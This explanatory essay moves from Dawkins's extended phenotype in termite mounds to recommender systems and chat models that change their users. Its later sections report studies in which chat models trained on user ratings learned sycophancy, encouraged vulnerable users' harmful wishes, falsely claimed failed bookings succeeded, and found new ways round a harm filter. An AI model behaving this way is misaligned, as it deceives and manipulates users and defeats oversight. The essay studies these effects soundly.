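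The puzzle about adaptation is less serious than Turner suggests, because selection acts on alleles one at a time. For an allele that makes workers build thicker walls, the environment includes the sun, the soil, the fungus and the effects of the termites' other genes. Similarly, the success of an allele that affects the liver depends on the composition of the blood, which depends partly on other genes, yet nobody concludes that the liver adapts to itself. Turner's puzzle is a problem for anyone who draws a single fixed boundary between an organism and its environment, but the gene-centred view doesn't need one.

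Regulation is also a difficult test to apply because it comes in degrees, and Turner needs to say how steady the conditions must be. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues report that temperatures inside termite nests vary by 0 to 4°C over a day, while the air outside varies by up to 20°C. Much of that steadiness comes from the mass of the soil, and the temperature in a cave is steady too. Carbon dioxide in the nest of *Odontotermes obesus* climbs to nearly 6% during the day and falls at night, so the colony either fails to regulate it closely or tolerates a wide range.

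Regulation also doesn't show whether the parts work for the same end. The baculovirus that blocks a caterpillar's moult helps to control the caterpillar's hormones, but few biologists would call the two one organism. Termites and their fungi share far more interests than the virus and the caterpillar do, but in many *Macrotermes* species they do not reproduce together. Winged termites found new colonies without any fungus, and their first workers go outside to collect spores that come from mushrooms on other mounds. A fungal allele that put more food into mushrooms could therefore spread even if it harmed the termites. In *Macrotermes bellicosus*, by contrast, the founding male carries the fungus, which links the success of the two more closely.

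Dawkins's point that genes which reproduce together tend to cooperate also applies to partner species. Turner's definition describes how well a colony works at a given time, but it does not explain why the partners cooperate or when they might stop.

### Dawkins's reply and the joint phenotype

Dawkins's 2004 article "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended" replied to both Turner and the niche-construction school. Its strict definition of an extended phenotype does not require the alleles that benefit to be in one body or one species. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, Dawkins puts termite mound chimneys in a museum case beside the organs animals use to exchange heat. He thus accepts Turner's comparison of the mound to an organ, but not the conclusion that the mound must belong to an organism.

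He answers the question of ownership in much the same way, because his imagined geneticists treat genes from different builders like the genes of one body. They include epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which alleles of another are present. If a termite allele changed the mound only when a certain strain of fungus was present, that would be ordinary epistasis, except that the interacting genes would belong to different species.

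The American biologist David Queller later supplied the mathematics. He uses the term "joint phenotype" for a trait that more than one organism affects, and his examples include how much of a leaf an insect eats. *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model* adds the chance that a predator catches its prey and how much food a cuckoo chick gets from its host. It contrasts these with private traits, which belong to one party. In a termite mound, the workers' building behaviour and the fungus's metabolic rate would be private traits, and the ventilation of the nest would be a joint phenotype.

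As Queller (2014), in *Joint phenotypes, evolutionary conflict and the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, showed, a joint phenotype evolves as a sum with one term for each species. For termites (T) and fungi (F), the expected change in ventilation is

Δc = V_T β_T + V_F β_F.

V is the species' additive genetic variance for ventilation, which measures how far inherited differences within that species make ventilation differ. β is the strength of selection on that species, or how much its relative fitness rises with each extra unit of ventilation. Some invented numbers show how the two combine, if we ignore the fact that termites and fungi have generations of different lengths:

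| Situation | Termite term | Fungus term | Change in ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both benefit from more air | 4 × 0.05 = +0.20 | 1 × 0.10 = +0.10 | +0.30 |
| More air helps the fungi but harms the termites | 4 × −0.05 = −0.20 | 1 × 0.10 = +0.10 | −0.10 |
| The same, but termites have no inherited variation | 0 × −0.05 = 0 | 1 × 0.10 = +0.10 | +0.10 |

Queller calls it conflict when selection on the two species has opposite signs, as in the last two rows. In the last row, ventilation rises even though this harms the termites. Their relative fitness falls by 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, without any change in their own genes. More generally, Queller shows that genetic variation in one species can change the average fitness of a population of another species.

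Turner's figure of 85% for the fungi's share of the metabolism measures air use, and it is not a term in the equation. It may influence β_F, since an organism that needs a lot of air may gain a lot from more of it, but the fungi's term is zero if they do not differ genetically in any way that affects ventilation. One would need to measure the variances to find out whose alleles are shaping the mound now, and to know their past values to find out whose alleles shaped it in the past.

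As *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* points out, the equation treats the details of the interaction as a black box, so it cannot explain how stale air leads a worker to pick up soil. Turner's physiology addresses that directly. But the idea of a joint phenotype answers his question about ownership without positing a new kind of organism, and it applies to enemies as well as partners.

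### Do mounds vary with genes?

Treating the mound as a joint phenotype allows for the effects of both sets of genes, but it doesn't show whether differences in either set cause differences between mounds. Nobody appears to have mapped the genetics of termite mounds as geneticists have for deer mouse burrows. Doing so would be very hard because a colony may contain a million or more workers and take years to build its mound.

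Comparisons between species give some evidence that genes affect mound building. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature and correlates with species identities of symbiotic fungi* compared two *Macrotermes* species living side by side in a Kenyan grassland. *M. michaelseni* built closed mounds, while *M. subhyalinus* built mounds with large openings, and the nests in the open mounds stayed cooler. Differences in climate between sites cannot explain this contrast, so it probably reflects inherited differences in building.

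But surroundings greatly affect the mounds that a single species builds. *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel* notes that *M. bellicosus* builds closed mounds in part of West Africa and open ones in Uganda. *How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds* goes further, reporting that no definite correlation between termite species and mound shape has been found. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues leave open whether climate, soil or genotype matters most.

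The Kenyan study's title also reports a correlation between mound architecture and the species of fungus. Fungal genes could affect how the mound is built. Equally, cooler, open nests could suit one fungus and warmer, closed nests another, so that the architecture influences which fungus grows there. Researchers could test these explanations by giving colonies of one termite species different fungi and comparing the mounds they built in the same place.

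### Heuweltjies and persistors

Turner's other challenge to Dawkins concerns how long mounds last. Western South Africa has many low, round mounds of soil called heuweltjies, Afrikaans for "little hills", many of them more than 20 metres across. Biologists usually attribute them to a harvester termite, *Microhodotermes viator*, which doesn't grow fungus. Turner gives their age as about 4,000 years. A colony lives three or four years, but others move in later, so a mound in continuous use would have housed more than a thousand colonies.

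Turner calls things like these "persistors" because they carry a form or a set of conditions into the future by lasting, whereas Dawkins's replicators do so by leaving copies. A new colony in an old heuweltjie starts with soil that earlier colonies loosened and enriched. Turner sees this as a kind of memory that does not depend on genes, and he thinks evolution can work on it.

A heuweltjie is an ecological inheritance, but that doesn't settle whether it is inheritance in the sense that natural selection requires, because selection on replicators needs variants that leave copies of themselves. Suppose a plain has 100 mounds, half of them sturdy, with a 90% chance of surviving each century, and half crumbly, with a 50% chance. After five centuries, about 30 sturdy mounds and two crumbly ones remain. The sturdy share has risen from 50% to 95%, so differences in persistence can change the mix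 of mounds without any copying.

But there are now only 32 mounds, and none is sturdier than the sturdiest of the original 100. Sorting without copying uses up the variety among the mounds. If mounds left copies, copies of the sturdy ones would replace the lost mounds, and some would be sturdier still. Later rounds of selection could then build on earlier ones, which is how selection produces something as complicated as an eye.

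Turner's best reply would be that each colony digs new tunnels in a heuweltjie and adds material to it, so changes can accumulate in a single mound over thousands of years. As with Laland's defence of niche construction, however, something else has to sort the useful changes from the harmful ones. The termites may do this, but their building behaviour is a product of selection on termites.

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle have both since argued that natural selection can act through differences in survival even where nothing reproduces. The example above supports them, but it also shows how little such selection can build. Eva Jablonka, whose critique of Dawkins appeared alongside Turner's, also rejected the focus on replicators. Her paper, *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004), put traits and the things that reproduce them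 at the centre. Her view allows inheritance without genes, but a heuweltjie would still have to help produce other heuweltjies that resembled it. One could test for this by checking whether new mounds resemble the mounds their founders came from more closely than the soil and the termites' own genes would predict. Such a resemblance seems unlikely, because winged termites take no part of the mound with them.

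A lasting mound could still affect which termite alleles spread, as a lasting dam could for beavers, if the builders' descendants take it over. Suppose, in the simplified beaver model, that a heuweltjie never erodes but each new colony descends from the previous one only one time in ten. The later gains that count for the builder's alleles then add up to 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on, or about 0.11 of the gain to one colony. Nearly all of that total comes from the first few successors, so it would hardly matter whether the mound lasted 40 years or 4,000.

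Researchers dispute the origin and age of the heuweltjies. Michael Cramer and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mounds were left behind when the soil around patches of vegetation eroded, and that termites moved in afterwards. In 2024 Michele Francis and colleagues, who attribute the mounds to termites, reported radiocarbon dates of up to about 34,000 years for inhabited mounds in Namaqualand. If Cramer and colleagues are right, termites did not build the heuweltjies, and a mound's great age would not be evidence that anything was regulating it.

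## Recommender systems that can change their users

Beavers, mice, parasites and termites change their surroundings partly because of their genes. Similarly, a recommender system, the program that chooses which videos, posts or articles a website shows each user, can change its users because of its weights. Many of these systems learn to predict what a user will click. Their predictions can become more accurate because the system has learned more about its users, or because its recommendations have changed the users so that their clicks are easier to predict. If a news site's recommendations turned half its readers into football fans and drove the rest away, its predictions would improve even if the system had learned nothing more about its original readers.

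Recommendations may change people even if training did not favour the change, just as a heavy bird leaves deep footprints that natural selection did not favour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* when training would favour a model because it changes people. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the problem before.

### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

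Krueger and colleagues coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender's inputs are its visitors and their clicks. Recommending inflammatory articles may change who visits, by attracting readers with extreme views and putting off moderate ones. Recommendations may also change the interests of existing readers. People who have seen a false news story once tend to find it more believable the next time, so they may become more likely to click on similar stories.

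These shifts are not always harmful. A collision warning system is meant to make drivers brake, which changes its own inputs. Some shifts also have causes outside the system. A crash predictor trained on summer data will receive data from snowy roads in winter, whatever it outputs.

In the paper's terminology, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the model's score. The incentive is revealed if the training method would make the behaviour more common than chance, given enough model capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A model pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

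Suppose football fans are easier to predict than other readers. There is then an incentive to drive the other readers away. But if developers train the model on a fixed file of last year's clicks, the model's outputs can't change who is in the file, so the incentive stays hidden. Even if training reveals the incentive, the model may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which articles make people leave.

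"Incentive" here describes the scoring and the training method, and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Krueger and colleagues also point out that hiding an incentive doesn't prevent the behaviour. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change people's tastes may still change them as a by-product, and its training does nothing to preserve them. An effect on users meets Dawkins's criterion only if the incentive is revealed, because only then does training favour some weights over others for having that effect.

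### A test with two predictions

To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built a simple test. At each step, a learner (a model in training) predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Its loss is the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. If its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number at the next step is exactly zero instead of random.

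Let both numbers have a variance of 1, meaning that each one's squared distance from zero averages 1. A learner that always predicts (0, 0) then has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has a higher loss on that number, about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. But from the next step on, it predicts the first number perfectly, so its total loss per step is also about 1.25. This is lower than 2, so there is an incentive to depart from the intended answer of (0, 0).

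Ordinary gradient descent still settles near zero. Suppose the second prediction is 0.51. Gradient descent calculates how the loss at this step depends on the predictions at this step. The previous step has already fixed whether the first number is random, so the second prediction can't affect this step's error on that number. Lowering it only reduces the error on the second number. The slope is 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction falls to about 0.41. Two steps later the first number is random again, but the calculation doesn't connect that loss with the earlier change.

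Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals it replaces the weights of the worst-performing 20% with copies from the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

Because the numbers are random, some learners' predictions drift above 0.5 by chance. Those learners soon have an average loss of about 1.25, while most of the others have 2, so the outer loop is more likely to copy them. Gradient descent keeps pulling the copies back towards zero, but the outer loop keeps making more. With large populations, the learners' second predictions often ended up well above zero. This almost never happened without an outer loop, although the loss was the same. Larger populations make an unusual learner more likely to appear, and shorter intervals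 give the outer loop more chances to copy it. With an outer loop, the effect on the first number meets Dawkins's criterion, since each learner has its own environment and keeps the benefit.

A second test used reinforcement learning. In each round a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point to its reward in that round but subtracts a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set up the training to count only the immediate reward, so the learners should have defected. Most did, but many cooperated under population-based training. So did learners under a different outer loop, which adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over several rounds.

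Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, produced lasting cooperation in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −½. Its estimate for cooperating can therefore include the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round. Lasting cooperation arose only from particular starting conditions, but it shows that a method meant to optimise only the next reward may still favour actions for their effect on later inputs.

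### Giving the benefit to someone else

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, a technique they call context swapping. A learner that makes the next number predictable has moved to another copy by the time that number appears, so a different learner benefits.

Two learners are enough to show how this works. One always predicts 0.51 for the second number and the other always predicts 0:

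| Arrangement | Average loss of the learner that predicts 0.51 | Average loss of the learner that predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each stays in its own environment | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| They swap after every step | 2.26 | 1.00 |

With swapping, the learner that predicts 0.51 is penalized for its inaccurate prediction and then moves to an environment where the first number is still random. The learner that predicts 0 moves to an environment where that number is always zero, so an outer loop would now copy it instead. Beavers face the same problem when they build a dam and unrelated beavers inherit the pond.

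In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was in the second test, where learners in a population of ten, with copying after every step, still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This is possibly because the learners move in a fixed order. In a small group, a learner may often follow a copy of itself into an environment, and the benefit then goes to the same weights, much as a beaver's child may take over its parent's pond.

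### A simulated news site

The next experiment was a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrived, a small neural network chose the top article, and the reader clicked on something. Krueger and colleagues built two effects into the simulation. The more the top article interested a reader, the more likely that reader became to return, and being shown an article always raised the reader's interest in that type. The audience and its tastes would therefore change under any recommender. The experiment tested whether an outer loop would make them change more.

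Across 20 runs, population-based training made the network's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the audience change faster and readers' interests change faster and further. Better predictions alone could explain some of this, since a recommender that shows people what they like will keep them coming back and reinforce their interests. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was low. The results held only when the simulation started with a fairly evenly mixed audience whose composition changed faster than its tastes.

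Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit the task, because the copies of the news site become different and a good recommendation on one may be a bad one on another. Their explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the cause of the additional change in users less certain. In the simple tests, swapping removed the behaviour, which showed that it depended on each learner benefiting from its own effects. Without that result here, the additional change might have come from some other consequence of copying the best networks.

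### A gradient with two terms

The simple tests are special cases of a general problem that *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes mathematically. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's weights, and z for one observation, such as a user and what that user clicked. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on that observation and D(θ) the distribution of observations once people are using the model. The expected loss, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk, is

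PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The weights appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient accordingly. If p(z; θ) is the probability of observing z when the model is in use, then

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log p(z; θ)].

The first expectation, which we can call the prediction term, gives the effect of better predictions for users as they are now. The second, the influence term, gives the effect of changing the users. It multiplies the loss on each observation by how much a change in the model's weights would alter that observation's probability. Gradient descent that included this term would tend to make badly predicted behaviour rarer.

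Ordinary retraining leaves the influence term out. Developers collect data from the current users, fit the model to the data as if they were fixed, release the new version and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues show the consequences with a biased coin, which could equally represent a click. Suppose that a site has two groups of users. The model predicts that a sports story will get a click with probability 0.5 + θ in one group and 0.5 − θ in the other. The true probabilities are 0.5 + (μ + εθ) and 0.5 − (μ + εθ), where μ is the difference that exists anyway and ε measures how far people follow the prediction. With invented values of μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the results for the group that likes sport are:

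| How developers choose θ | θ | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to data from before the model had any influence | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrain until θ stops changing | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimise the performative risk | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes θ from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. At 0.25 the model predicts its own users correctly, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. The model with the lowest loss instead predicts a click rate of 83% when the true rate is 77%. This exaggeration pushes the two groups further apart, which makes their clicks easier to predict. When θ is 0.25, the prediction term is zero and the influence term is −0.1, so a larger θ would lower the loss. Retraining still stops at 0.25 because it doesn't use the influence term.

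The users have still changed. In this example, they click 75% of the time by the end of retraining, but would have clicked 70% of the time without the model's influence. Training never favoured that increase, though each new version of the model adapted to it. Niche-construction theorists would recognise this pattern, in which a by-product changes the conditions for what comes next.

Retraining doesn't always converge. If everyone clicks when the model predicts a probability below one half, and nobody does otherwise, retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when users respond weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved. They also show that any stable model then lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of the best one, where ε is the users' sensitivity to the weights, L measures how sharply the loss varies with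 the data, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can nevertheless have the highest performative risk of all, even with a well-behaved loss function and a weak response from users.

### Learning and steering

To follow the influence term, developers would need to know how users respond to each change in the weights, and usually they don't. Izzo and colleagues estimate this response by comparing the data from successive versions of a model. Their method needs at least as many earlier versions as there are weights, so in this form it can't be used for a model with millions of them. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with the original paper, describes an alternative in which developers try modified versions and observe how the loss changes.

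An outer loop works this way, and it can find improvements that following even the full gradient would miss. In Krueger's test, the long-run loss rises from 2 to 2.25 as the second prediction goes from 0 to 0.5, then drops to 1.25. On both sides of the drop, following the slope lowers the prediction. Only comparing learners on opposite sides of the drop shows that the higher prediction is better.

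Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, apply the distinction between learning and steering to companies. A company learns when it fits a model to past data, and steers when it also accounts for how the model will change people's behaviour. They note that a company can steer without any theory of its users by running A/B tests, in which it gives different versions to randomly chosen groups and keeps whichever gets better results.

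How much a company can gain by steering its users depends on its performative power, which Hardt and colleagues define as the largest average change in people's data that any model available to the company could cause. If this power is small, ordinary training on past data gives nearly the best possible result. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, while two companies that offer perfect substitutes may have none. Selection for changing users should therefore matter most on platforms that people find hard to leave.

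An A/B test can favour such changes only if they happen before the test ends. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes models in which a population responds gradually and the loss to minimise is the loss after people have finished adjusting. If tastes take a year to change and a test lasts two weeks, most of the effect comes too late to influence which version the company keeps. The versions also have to learn separately, because if both retrain on the pooled data of all users, each benefits from changes the other caused, as in context swapping.

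### What platforms train for

Real recommenders often optimise engagement rather than accuracy. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube changed its main target around 2011 or 2012 from the share of recommendations that users clicked to the time they spent watching. Other platforms came to use similar measures, such as whether people finish a video or share it. Hardt and colleagues point out that the difference between learning and steering applies to these targets too. A platform can increase viewing time by finding videos that people already want to watch, or by changing what they want.

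Most recommender systems are still trained for short-term results. *RecoMind* (2025) describes existing industrial systems as supervised, meaning that they learn from examples of past behaviour, and says that this brings short-term gains but can make the content repetitive. Reinforcement learning could instead optimise a whole session, but switching an existing system to it is costly and risky. That cost may be part of why the incentive to change users stays hidden on many platforms.

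Some developers now optimize recommenders over longer periods. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender trained on what users do after a recommendation, including whether they continue from one item to the next and which interests they show. Rewards based on this behavior stand in for long-term engagement and retention, which developers can measure only after a delay. In a long-running A/B test, the method significantly improved both.

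That system's training signal rewards a recommendation for what the user does later. If showing someone a new kind of item gave them a lasting taste for it, their later clicks could add to the recommendation's reward. Training therefore comes closer to selecting for influence on users. But better retention doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, since users would also stay longer if the system had identified their existing tastes sooner.

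### Do deployed recommenders change people?

The best recent evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithmic feed selected and ranked posts, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. The chronological feed showed only the latest posts from followed accounts. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

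Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

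Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm had changed whom they followed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and by the end of the study their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A list of followed accounts stays in place when the algorithm is off, as a pond remains after the beavers stop building.

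This may help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also mention studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see ever more of what they already agree with. X may simply differ from these platforms. Participants in the X experiment had chosen their original feeds, so those who switched the algorithm on may have differed in unmeasured ways from those who switched it off. Most participants' compliance was self-reported, and the changes in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

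The experiment gives good evidence of an effect on users, but it compared two feeds, not two ways of training the algorithm, so it can't show that training favoured the effect. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and a higher share of them were conservative. Perhaps the system promoted posts that held people's attention, and the change in their opinions was a by-product. The preferences of X's owner could also have influenced the ranking, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. The change in opinions would meet Dawkins's criterion only if X had kept some version of the algorithm because users whose views had changed were more engaged as a result.

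A field experiment on a short-video platform shows the other half of the loop, in which users' behaviour changes the recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night viewing. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and their overall use by 2.18%, and their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

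Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed a taste that people already had. The recommender had rarely shown these users videos of celebrities, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The users' response to the reminders supplied that data, and the system then recommended more such videos. On this account, the lasting change was in the recommender and not in the users.

That is plausible, but repeated exposure could also have created some of the taste. A strong response from people who had seen few celebrity videos before would fit both explanations, since they had the most to discover and the most room to change. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes the general difficulty. When people repeatedly choose similar things, the earlier choices may have influenced the later ones, or both may reflect tastes the researchers can't observe.

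Either way, the platform decided to run the campaign. The recommender had not learned to do so, and only adjusted to the data the campaign had changed, as it would in ordinary retraining. The experiment therefore shows that a temporary change in what people watch can have a lasting effect on what they are recommended, but it gives no evidence that training rewards a recommender for changing its users.

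A more direct test would vary the training. A platform could train one recommender on immediate clicks and a second on what users do weeks later, assign users to them at random, and measure their tastes with surveys as well as clicks. Halfway through, it could swap the two groups of users. If the second recommender had done well by changing its users, the first should gain some of that advantage when it receives them.

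## Chat models trained on their users' approval

The experiments on deployed recommenders could not show whether training had favoured the changes in users or only caused them. Chat models offer a more direct case. Many chat services let users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. If a developer uses those ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning, training increases users' favourable reactions and follows the influence term that ordinary retraining of a recommender leaves out.

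People usually approve of correct and useful answers. But someone may approve of a reply because it flatters them or hides a failure, and the rating looks the same. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users "sycophancy."

### What a model learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user and rated the replies.

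In each round of training, the model held a batch of conversations, and the researchers picked out those with the highest and lowest total ratings. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then adjusted the weights to make replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely. The next round used the adjusted model. The competing variants are different replies from the same weights, and a kind of reply spreads when its ratings lead training to make similar replies more common.

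| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a problem, such as drinking | Support for the harmful wish | To encourage it, even when the wish was for violence or theft |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Hearing that the booking worked | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The good experience a user has after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
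| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, almost all of the model's replies were harmless, except for some of its advice on risky acts. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues had not expected this, because the method relies on chance differences between replies to find anything new. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

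Most of these replies exploit something already true of the user. In the political setting, the user's opinions stay the same and the model learns to match them, much as a recommender can find videos that someone already likes. But the advice on risky acts works by changing what the user does. The model plays down the risk, and the user tries smoking, enjoys it, and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The score adds up the ratings from the whole conversation, so the first reply gets credit for what the user did afterwards.

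That sequence meets all three parts of Dawkins's criterion. The user's behaviour varies with the model's replies, it affects which replies training strengthens, and the benefit goes to the replies that caused the behaviour. However, the researchers wrote the sequence into the simulation, and they call this particular setup unrealistic.

### Two users in a hundred

In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Few real people would approve of a counsellor who encouraged them to drink, so Williams and colleagues then divided the users with personal problems into two groups. Most were independent and gave higher ratings to sound advice. The rest were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and they gave higher ratings when it encouraged their harmful behaviour.

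The model learned to use the users' background information to tell the groups apart. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences in background were enough to produce this result even when the vulnerable users were not described as gullible.

Some invented numbers show why so small a group can matter. Suppose that independent users give sound advice an average rating of 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users give sound advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are:

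| The model's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.790 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 0.802 |

Targeting raises the overall average rating by only 0.012, but it raises the rating by 0.6 in each conversation with a vulnerable user, however few such users there are. When the group is smaller, the model trains on fewer of these examples, but they still favour encouragement.

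If the model couldn't tell users apart, it would have to treat them all alike, and encouragement would earn a higher average only if more than about 54% of them were vulnerable. Paid raters are harder to exploit partly for this reason. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general.

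### Remedies that selected for something else

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, first mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model still encouraged harmful wishes, though it did better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests had already missed the problem when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The trained model scored the same as the original because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

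The second remedy used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather, and the filter was less likely to catch this. Users still gave better ratings to responses that hid the failed booking, so when the filter removed one way of hiding it, training favoured another.

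The experiments involved no real users. They give good evidence that training will find and strengthen harmful replies if some users reward them, but they don't measure how many real people would reward such replies.

### Ratings from real people

Meta has trained a larger model on real users' reactions. People who use its chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart. They used its predictions as part of the reward for Llama 3 70B, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

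Meta trained two models with the new reward, one with a weaker version and one with a stronger version, and randomly assigned users to one of these or to a model trained without it. The weaker reward increased hearts by 9.7% and the stronger one by 28%. The replies became noticeably more cheerful. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both models, and helpfulness fell further with the stronger reward. When Meta pushed the reward too far, the model began to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

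People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the predictor had probably learned to associate hearts with farewells. During training, the model's replies were scored by this predictor rather than by a person, so a farewell could earn a high score even if it had no effect on any user. The researchers used real reactions only to compare the finished models. They judged that the weaker reward gave a better balance, although it did not produce the most hearts.

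*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models, searching people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

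Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. A rating given when the user first reads the message would not reflect that regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which responses people would prefer, so that developers can use its predictions as a reward. Although the model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, it sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

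Most of the risky conversations did not visibly harm anyone, and the people who leave ratings may not be typical users. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the ratings suggest that an incentive is present, but they do not show that Anthropic's training revealed it. Whether it did depends on how much the company used these ratings and what other rewards it combined them with.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

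The best-documented case in a widely used product is GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In the update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

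Users' approval was also why OpenAI launched the update. The company first gave it to a small group of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use seemed to show that they liked it. OpenAI went ahead even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off and nobody had run a specific test for sycophancy.

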